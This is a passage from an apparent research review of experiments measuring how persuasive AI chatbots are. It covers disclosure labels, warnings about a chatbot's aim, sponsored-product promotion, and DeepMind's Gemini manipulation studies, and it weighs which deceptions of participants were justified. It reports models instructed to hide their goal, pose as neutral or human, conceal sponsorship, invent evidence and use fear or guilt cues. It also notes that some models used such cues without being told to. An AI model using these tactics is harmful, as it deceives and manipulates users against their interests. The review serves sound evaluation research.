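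In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the kind of notice that the EU's AI Act now requires (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). They recruited 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the partner was an AI. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but people recognized the AI without it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

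So an evaluator who does not say whether the chatbot is an AI, as in the earlier example of "Sam", should not assume that participants think they are talking to a human. Keeping people from realizing that they are chatting with an AI now probably requires quite an elaborate lie.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) told some participants that their AI partner was human and found that this lie affected the results. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine who had agreed on Prolific to take part in deceptive studies. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Some participants knew that their partner was an AI. Others were told they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this credible, the researchers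 delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which may explain the difference.

The final sample of 554 excludes 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They made up roughly a third of those given the human label, and they may have been the hardest to persuade. If none of them changed their minds, the average fall for everyone given the human label would be about 9 points before any comparison with the control group, against 7 for the AI label. If they moved as much as people given the AI label, the average fall would be about 11. The human label therefore probably increased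 persuasion, but by less than the headline result suggests.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health than on other topics, and warier now than when Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment. Either could be true. The safest reading for evaluators is that hiding that the persuader is an AI makes little difference in tests of policy arguments but could matter in tests of medical advice.

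A label can also matter when a claim depends on where the material came from. A photograph is evidence of an event only if it is genuine, whereas the quality of an argument about fund fees doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images supported, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

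### What people assume about an AI

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read arguments against their own position on issues such as vaccination. When they believed an AI had produced the arguments, they were more open to the other side and more willing to share what they had read. The experiments measured openness rather than changes of opinion, so their results are compatible with the finding that labels do not change persuasion.

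Tormala's explanation is that people think AI has no intent to persuade, isn't inherently biased and has access to a great deal of information. If he is right, telling participants that they are talking to an AI may lead them to assume it isn't trying to persuade them. An evaluator who discloses the AI but not its aim would then be withholding the more important fact.

People do object to AI persuaders when someone describes the practice to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned political conversation. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it would use a human or a chatbot. People judged persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than informational outreach, and they judged chatbots more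 harshly than humans.

This experiment does not measure persuasion, because nobody in it had the conversation. But in Britain, people were also less willing to take part when the aim was to persuade. An evaluator who announces that aim in the recruitment notice may therefore lose the people who most dislike being persuaded, and overestimate how persuasive the chatbot would be in the wider population. Disclosing the aim after people have joined reduces this risk, though some may still leave.

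### Warning that the AI may be biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to invent evidence. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

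- The first group saw no information about bias.
- The second read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts.
- The third read that the AI's training data favoured the political party they opposed.
- The fourth also read about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

In the first group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points in the third group and by 0.86 in the fourth, where persuasion was 28% weaker than in the first. Participants in the fourth group wrote and argued more, much as people in the older forewarning experiments thought of counterarguments. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

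The warnings in this experiment were about the model's political leanings and did not disclose that it had been instructed to change the participant's mind. The 28% reduction therefore reflects an attack on the chatbot's credibility, which may have a different effect from honestly disclosing its aim.

The warnings also show that giving different people different true facts can still deceive them. DiGiuseppe and Robison write that they used only factual information and authentic images to avoid deceiving anyone. But Republicans read about a "liberal skew" in the training data and Democrats about a "right-wing skew". The data cannot lean both ways overall, so at least one group was probably left with a false impression.

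### Disclosing that an option is sponsored

The experiment closest to the savings chatbot is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), where 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

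Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, and which books they thought the system had promoted. In the table, detection is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
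| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels are not enough to protect consumers, which is fair because over half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. But the labels may still have had an effect. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 10 points, and based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The researchers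 also did not randomly assign people between the two chatbots, because they tested the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February.

It is also unclear how participants interpreted the labels. Many who were shown them did not report any bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be bias. After the debriefing, participants could decide again whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one with labels. This suggests that participants learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. A "Sponsored" label shows which book the seller wants to promote, but not that the chatbot is playing down all the others, which was one of its most effective tactics.

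The last two rows of the table are relevant to the first step of the argument for deception, that manipulation works partly through concealment. The chatbot that hid its intent was 14.8 points less successful than the one whose promotion was disclosed, and here the researchers did assign people at random. To avoid notice, the chatbot wrote less about the sponsored books, tailored its pitch less to the reader and disparaged the alternatives less. Concealment therefore reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness more than disclosure seems to have. Concealment could still help a chatbot that posed as neutral without holding back its best tactics, but an evaluator should not assume that the most secretive version of a model is the most persuasive.

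### Disclosing the aim to persuade

Few experiments tell participants that the AI is trying to persuade them, although this is the closest test of what is lost by being open. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did so with a third group, who saw the same AI label as the second group, but their notice also included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. A banner above and below the chat window repeated the warning throughout the conversation.

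Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half the rise in the other two groups. Participants argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also talked to it for slightly longer, so people leaving early does not explain the smaller effect. The warning lowered the estimated effect for all 60 policies in the experiment.

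All three groups used the same chatbot, which was instructed to hide its goal. An evaluator can therefore test a model that hides its goal while telling participants what that goal is. The test then measures how well the model persuades people who know what it is hiding.

This experiment could overstate or understate how much openness would affect an evaluation's results. The notice disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal, and people may distrust a chatbot more if they read that it has orders to keep something from them than if they read only that it will argue for one side. On the other hand, the researchers had told everyone that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the first group had a strong hint. People who think a bank's chatbot is neutral have more to learn from disclosure and might react more strongly.

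*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found a similar reduction with a much vaguer warning. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with an AI that usually argued against their initial view. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of fifteen topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. Some first read that AI models can have motives other than giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

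Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. They may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more, because some of the change in both groups was probably not persuasion. People who start with an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody has persuaded them. The AI argued against people's initial views, so this shift would look like persuasion, and a warning cannot prevent it.

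In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave another group the same warning and also told them which side the AI would take. This group's opinions changed about as little as those of the group that read only the general warning. But the estimates are imprecise enough that naming the side could still have made a difference of about three points in either direction, which is about the size of the warning's own effect.

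Orchinik and Rand's general warning about persuasion roughly halved the effect in these experiments, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about bias made no detectable difference. The wording may explain why. The notice described bias as a flaw that designers try to correct, whereas the warning mentioned motives. People may tolerate mistakes in a source but argue back when they suspect that someone wants something from them. The topics also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation, but an experiment with both warnings on the same topic could test it.

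### Comparing the results

The table shows each result as a percentage of the AI's effect without the disclosure. For the book experiment, that effect is the 34-point gap between the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one. The last column gives an approximate 95% range. Most of these percentages and ranges are rough calculations from the published figures, and they don't account for uncertainty about the size of the effect without the disclosure.

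| What researchers disclosed | Experiment | Change in the AI's effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (compared with no label) | Gallegos and colleagues | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| The partner is an AI (compared with no label) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0% | −19% to +20% |
| The partner is an AI (compared with posing as human) | Chen and colleagues | 0% | −18% to +18% |
| The partner is an AI (compared with posing as human) | Ballot and colleagues | −43% | −67% to −19% |
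| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −2% | −17% to +12% |
| The AI favours the party you oppose (longer warning) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% | −40% to −16% |
| Some books are sponsored, and which ones | Salvi and colleagues | −17% | −36% to +3% |
| People can prompt AIs to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | −48% | −60% to −37% |
| This AI's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | −54% | −73% to −35% |

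None of the first three experiments alone rules out a reduction of a sixth, but if they all measure the same thing, their combined results make a change of more than about a tenth in either direction unlikely. This is reasonable evidence that an AI label has little effect in arguments about policy.

Researchers can also test whether a label makes no difference by deciding beforehand how small a difference would count as none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this limit at 3.7 points, and their AI label passed the equivalence test. But 3.7 points is 29% of the chatbot's effect, so a reduction as large as the one from DiGiuseppe and Robison's longer warning would fall just inside the limit. The range in the table is therefore more informative than the word "equivalent".

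Boissin and colleagues report very strong evidence that identity made no difference, with a Bayes factor of about 518,000. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data. The simpler model here left out the partner's identity, its conversational style and every interaction involving either, six terms in all. The Bayes factor therefore supports leaving out all six together, and is weaker evidence about identity alone than its size suggests.

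The range for the sponsored books result includes both no effect and a reduction larger than the 28% from the partisan warning, so this experiment isn't proof that disclosure is unimportant or that people ignore labels.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The two largest reductions come mainly from ratings of political opinions, which participants can adjust without consequence. People who have just read a warning about manipulation may guess that the researchers hope to see them resist. Salvi and colleagues measured which book participants chose when they expected to receive it, and found a smaller reduction. Part of the halving could therefore be a demand effect rather than resistance. But people also care less about which free book they get than about politics, and based on the forewarning research, we would expect less resistance for that reason alone. An experiment that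 told participants the aim of a chatbot advising them on their own money would help separate these explanations.

### Which kinds of concealment matter

Of the five things that researchers can hide, the aim to persuade seems to matter most. In the experiments on political topics, telling people that an AI aimed to persuade them, or even that it might, roughly halved persuasion. This supports the second step of the argument for deception, that people who know a persuader's aim respond differently. Evaluators cannot use this figure to correct the results of an open test, because the reduction could be smaller for consumer choices and larger for a chatbot that people trust to be neutral.

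Hiding which option the AI favours seems to add little once people know that it is meant to persuade them. The direct evidence for this is the second experiment by Orchinik and Rand, which was too small to settle the question, but its result agrees with the older research on forewarning.

Hiding that the partner is an AI usually makes little difference to how persuasive it is, though health may be an exception. Evaluators have no reason to disguise a chatbot that will identify itself as an AI in ordinary use. The case for disguise is stronger when the threat is an AI that poses as a person, for example in an influence campaign on social media.

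None of these experiments varied whether participants knew that the organisations or stakes were invented. The forewarning research suggests that telling people a fund is fictional might make them easier to persuade. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same conversation but telling only one beforehand that the fund does not exist.

These experiments also cannot show what happens when people do not know they are in a study, since all the participants had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use with a single openly persuasive conversation, and finds that the covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect. This comparison does not isolate the effect of concealment, because the topic rarely came up in everyday use, while the open conversation was entirely about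 it.

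## Large experiments with openly persuasive AI

While studies that vary the disclosure test the effect of a warning, four larger sets of experiments measure how persuasive AI models are and which models and techniques work best. In all four, the AI argues openly for a position instead of posing as a neutral adviser. However, an AI can argue openly even if the researchers never told participants that it would, and in at least two of the four, the researchers withheld something important from participants.

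### What participants knew

The largest experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. The researchers told participants in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, but instructed the models not to reveal that their goal was to persuade. They explained this goal in the debriefing. The models' aim was therefore hidden, but it was probably easy to guess because they argued for one side from the start.

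Many participants should also already have read, in the debriefing from an earlier study, that the researchers were testing whether AI could persuade them. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants is a total across three studies, and only 42,357 different people took part. The other 34,620 participations, or 45%, were by people who had taken part before. Comparing these people with newcomers would give some idea of whether knowing the aim weakened the effect, though less reliably than a randomised experiment.

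In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in elections in three countries. According to a referee's report published with the paper, participants knew they were talking to an AI. The referees, who reviewed an earlier draft with only American data, do not mention whether participants also knew the AI's aim.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people on Prolific for two experiments with seven models. The topics were the federal minimum wage and college fees for undocumented immigrants. In the sample conversation they publish, the AI introduces itself as "an AI designed to discuss and persuade on important policy issues". This is as open as a chatbot can reasonably be, but they do not report whether every model did so.

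In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which.

| Experiment | What participants knew about the partner | About its aim | About the study's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | It might be an AI | Withheld until the debriefing | Explained in the debriefing |
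| Lin and colleagues | It was an AI | Not mentioned by the referees | Not mentioned by the referees |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | It was an AI, at least in the sample conversation | It would try to persuade them, at least in the sample conversation | Not reported |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Withheld | Not reported | Not reported |

This evidence does not support calling any of the four free of deception, although the withholding in the last one may have misled few people. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the best human persuaders took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that nearly everyone recognised an unlabelled AI, and these participants had an even easier task. The researchers did not ask them what they thought, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected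 the later ones.

### Comparing models and techniques

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, and compared the change with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points, while a version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. The researchers believe the two are about the same size and differ only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage, so an evaluator cannot infer a model's persuasiveness from its size.

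They also randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It was 2.3 points more effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

If disclosing the aim had halved every effect, as it roughly did in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and left the margins of error unchanged, the advantage of the fact-based strategy would have fallen to about 1.1 points. Its 95% range, 0.7 to 1.6, would still be clearly above zero. The advantage of personalisation would have fallen to 0.2 points, with a range from almost exactly zero to 0.4. In a study this large, then, disclosure would do little to obscure big differences. Hiding the aim mainly helps to detect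 small ones, and recruiting more participants would also achieve that.

The choice of instructions may affect model rankings more than disclosure does. Chen, Kalla and Le gave some models a plain instruction to persuade and others the fact-based instruction that had worked well in the earlier study. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model in their second experiment increased the share of participants who took its side.

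| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-based instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the fact-based one. These averages are imprecise, with standard errors of two to five points, but the drop is clear in the largest group, people who supported a higher minimum wage. GPT-5 turned 18.1% of them against it with the plain instruction and 9.9% with the fact-based one, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with the fact-based instruction, which worked best on older models, would have missed almost half of its persuasive power, regardless of what the developer told participants.

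These results are useful to an evaluator, and none of them obviously depended on hiding anything. But the strategies tested all involved arguing for a side, so the experiments could not have detected a technique that works only while people believe the adviser is neutral.

### AI against expert persuaders

A competent human might be as persuasive as a model that moves people by 12 points, so a developer needs a human comparison to judge whether to worry. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore recruited increasingly skilled human opponents. They began with ordinary Prolific workers, then ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also hired professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

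All figures in the table are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. This led them to write longer messages with more facts, but any gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

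Slowing the AI down made much more difference. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available. A human might do better face to face, where an AI could not present 300 words all at once.

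Hiding the partner's identity from participants is easier to justify here than in most persuasion studies, because people who know they are talking to a world champion may be more impressed by what he writes. But many participants could probably recognize an AI by its speed alone, so hiding its identity may not have achieved much. The slowed-down AI offers the fairest comparison, because the speed and length of its replies did not give it away.

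### Donations as a measure of persuasion

In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured behaviour instead of ratings. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

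In the paper's first version, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per participant compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence, which is the basis for the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective. In the revised version of November 2026, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. Its 95% range in the first version ran from zero to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead in that version, 10.8 pence, is more reliable, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

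This design avoids a common reason for deceiving participants. Researchers often invent a charity or a bonus because they want participants to believe a decision has real consequences when it doesn't. Here the charity and the money were both real, and participants could lose at most the £1 they had just been given. Measuring behaviour is also useful because a developer that relied on attitude ratings could misidentify which model is the greater concern. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

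The obvious limitation is that the stakes are small. Giving away 20 pence of a windfall is very different from moving one's savings, and researchers cannot ethically close that gap by raising the amount until someone is harmed. Most people also approve of donating to Save the Children. A model that can persuade people to donate may be less able to persuade them to make a bad investment, where they have reason to be on guard.

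### Could these be demand effects?

The control groups do not rule out demand effects. Participants who have just heard ten minutes of argument for one side of an immigration question have a fairly good idea which answer the researchers would like, while those who chatted about cats or office work have no idea. If the first group changes its answers out of politeness, that change adds to the measured persuasive effect.

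Researchers can check whether participants were only being polite by asking them again later. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversation. In the draft of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the referees read, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Politeness could explain these results only if participants remembered which side the AI had taken and still wanted to oblige. It seems more likely that they had changed their minds. But the effect that remained is only a minimum estimate of how much the AI persuaded them at first, because the part that disappeared could have been politeness or real persuasion that wore off.

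The minimum is too low to be of much use after five to ten months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also gave people from the donation experiment another £1, and could no longer detect any effect of the AI on how much those people donated. Ordinary forgetting could explain both results.

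The one-month result also suggests that debriefing may not fully undo persuasion. More than a third of the effect remained, even though Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had told everyone at the end of the study that the model "was designed to present arguments in a persuasive manner" and invited them to reflect on any change in their views. Some of the lasting effect may have been a reasonable response to good arguments. However, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate, and the debriefing warned only in general terms that AI can be wrong, without telling participants which of the claims they had heard were false.

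Human comparison groups are a better check on how much of the AI's effect could be politeness. Ordinary Prolific workers moved people by 4.7 points, and it was presumably just as obvious which side they were on. If politeness depends on knowing what answer the partner wants, it should be about equal in both groups. Even if politeness explained the workers' entire effect, the AI would still have moved people by 8.2 points beyond that. This calculation doesn't hold if people are more eager to please a partner who argues well, but then they are at least responding to the arguments.

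Chen, Kalla and Le's study includes a weaker version of this check. A human campaign video increased support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. The video lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes, so participants had much more time to take in the chatbots' arguments and to notice which opinion they were meant to adopt. Chen, Kalla and Le also measured opinions only immediately afterwards, which makes their study the most exposed of the four to demand effects.

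Donating out of politeness costs participants money, but £1 is a small sum, and most people in the money tasks of de Quidt and colleagues did the favour the researchers asked for. The donation result is convincing because it combines real money with a comparison to canvassers, who asked for the same donation to the same charity and got less.

Demand effects therefore cannot plausibly explain why the AI was more persuasive than humans, and they probably explain less than half of its total effect. An evaluator who needs a more precise estimate could use the opposite instructions that de Quidt and colleagues propose.

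### What these experiments leave out

The most important omission from these experiments is an AI that hides whose side it is on. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told their models to conceal their goal, but also to start persuading right after saying hello. The savings chatbot would work quite differently, because it poses as an impartial adviser, asks friendly questions and mentions the Harbour Fund only at the end. Larger studies of the same kind would not help to measure its effect.

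The experiments also provide little evidence about a model that lies whenever it is useful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up evidence if that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instruction, a difference that could be chance. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. In the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, models that were free to invent evidence were far more persuasive than one restricted to accurate claims, so false claims may matter more when the position itself is false. Evaluators can study this openly if they warn participants in advance, as Costello and colleagues did.

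These experiments also don't cover long relationships. In the two studies led by Hackenburg, participants typically talked for nine to 14 minutes with a partner they had never met, and Chen, Kalla and Le ended their conversations after about eight minutes. People who use the same assistant every day may come to trust it, or may learn to discount its opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up. Such a test requires a longer study but not necessarily a more secretive one, although the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion was both.

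Finally, everyone in these studies had signed up for paid research. In both studies led by Hackenburg, participants also had to pass a short writing test, which screens out people unwilling to type. They only had to stay for two turns, and in the 2025 study they stayed for an average of seven. But a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Real campaigns also have to reach people who would never start a conversation. If a bank's chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 12 points, but only one customer in twenty opens the chat window, the average effect across all customers is 0.6 points. Evaluators could estimate that share without deceiving anyone, by counting how many people use similar chatbots already in service.

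## AI evaluations that hide the aim inside a consented study

In the large persuasion experiments, the AI argued for one side from the first message, so participants could easily tell its aim. Other researchers have tested models that pose as helpful advisers while pursuing a hidden goal. Their participants agreed to join a study but did not know it was about manipulation. Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models this way. Its experiments involved seven deceptions, and the results depended on some of them much more than others.

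### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The participants were 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India, all from online platforms for paid tasks. They began by giving a rating from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups of about equal size:

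- The first group talked to a model with a hidden aim and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. This is the manipulative version.
- The second group talked to a model with a hidden aim but no instructions to use those cues. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. This is the goal-only version.
- The third group read a set of cards instead of talking to a model.

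The cards were one-sided too, so the studies measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A very persuasive model could still get a low score if the cards were nearly as persuasive.

Participants then gave a second rating and made two decisions, one of which seemed to cost them money. The table gives the amounts for the United States.

| Subject | What the model promoted | Decision without money | Decision with money |
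|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, or opposition to it | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
| Finance | A stable fund or a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus in the chosen funds |
| Health | One of two food supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement |

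Google DeepMind published the first results in 2025, in the model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 paper explains the method and adds figures on how often the model used manipulative cues. According to King, the company is releasing everything other researchers need to run the same studies. Anyone who uses these materials unchanged will repeat the deceptions.

### What the studies found

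The paper separates people whose existing opinion grew stronger from people who changed sides. The table shows where the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

| Subject | Opinion grew stronger | Changed sides | Decision without money | Decision with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference |
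| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only version did worse than the cards | The manipulative version beat the cards and the goal-only version | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least in health. Its safety training may have made it cautious about health, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, which would lower the model's score even if the model was just as good.

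Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate or spend, even though their opinions strengthened less often. A developer that tested only Americans would have missed this difference.

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the manipulative version's responses and in 8.8% of the goal-only version's. So a model that has a goal sometimes uses these tactics without being told to. The manipulative version used them more than three times as often but was no more successful on policy than the goal-only version.

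The researchers also checked whether particular cues correlated with success. They later found an error in how they had filtered the data, and the corrected results are mixed. Participants changed their opinions and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but changed their beliefs more where it maligned other people or encouraged doubt about the participant's environment. These correlations are exploratory, because the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. A model may also turn to fear when a participant is already resisting, so the results don't show that appeals to fear backfire.

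### Which deceptions the results needed

The table lists what participants believed, or could reasonably have believed, that was not true.

| What participants believed | How the researchers misled them | Results that relied on it | Honest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI had no side to promote | Withholding | Probably the size of every effect | None, if the question is how well secret influence works |
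| They were beta testing an investment or health platform | Misstatement | None | A true but incomplete description of the task |
| Non-profits were partners in the study and would receive donations | Misstatement | The donation decision, and perhaps the petition | Real non-profits and real donations |
| The two funds existed | Misstatement | None | Real funds with their names hidden |
| A replay of market history would decide their return | Misstatement | The investment decision | Run the replay |
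| The supplements existed and a retailer would supply a trial | Misstatement | The decision to buy a trial | Two harmless real products, which would change the question |
| The cards summarised search results, analysts' views or focus groups | Misstatement | None, and it may have distorted the comparison | Cards without a claimed source |

Hiding the aim is the easiest of these to defend. In experiments on political topics, telling people that an AI was meant to persuade them roughly halved its effect, so the DeepMind studies would probably have measured smaller effects if participants had known the aim.

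The beta-test cover story is much harder to defend, because the researchers could have hidden their aim without it by telling participants, "You will discuss two funds with an AI and then choose between them." This is true, and it leaves out what the cover story was meant to hide. The cover story may also have made the study less realistic. People testing a product may follow its suggestions just to see how it works, which they rarely do with their own savings.

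To stop participants from looking up the invented non-profits, the researchers prohibited them from leaving the browser window during the study. Looking things up is one of the main ways people protect themselves from manipulation, and a voter who hears a surprising claim from a chatbot can normally open another tab. The deception was supposed to make the stakes feel real, but this rule made the situation less realistic. Using real non-profits would have removed the need for it.

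If the non-profits are real, the researchers would be using a manipulative AI to raise money for political causes. They could limit this problem by holding each donation until after the debriefing and then asking the participant to confirm it. The experiment in which canvassers and an AI raised money for Save the Children avoided the problem by using a cause that most people already approve of, but that would not work in a study of divisive policies. A real petition is harder to justify because a signature may influence a public decision. Researchers could instead ask people whether they would sign, though some who say yes might not sign a real petition.

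The finance studies could easily have been run without deception. The researchers could have used two real funds, told participants that the names were hidden to prevent recognition, and paid them according to how the funds performed in a randomly chosen past period. Participants believed that their bonus might double, stay the same or halve, so this would have cost at most one extra dollar per person in the American study. The extra cost across all the finance studies would probably have been a few thousand dollars, which is very little for a company like Google.

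Health is the difficult case. In each pair of supplements, one worked better but had more side effects, and the other was safer but less reliable. Researchers should not use a manipulative AI to persuade people to take a real product with side effects. If they say at the start that the supplements are invented, participants can't spend a real bonus on them. Harmless products, such as two herbal teas, would make the purchase real but remove the risk that made the choice interesting. I would keep the supplements fictional, tell participants so, and drop the purchase, since people can still rate products they know are invented.

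The invented sources for the cards weakened the results most. Participants believed that the cards drew on top Google results in the policy studies, summarised analysts' opinions in the finance studies, and came from focus groups in the health studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the focus group reviews may have been more appealing than the other cards. If so, a false label in the comparison group partly explains the finding that the model was least effective in health. Giving the cards no source, or the same source in all three subjects, would have avoided this.

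Of the three decisions with invented financial consequences, only the investment decision showed a clear difference between the model and the cards. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, but a developer that repeats the studies now has less reason to invent donations and supplement trials.

### Stakes that were only apparent

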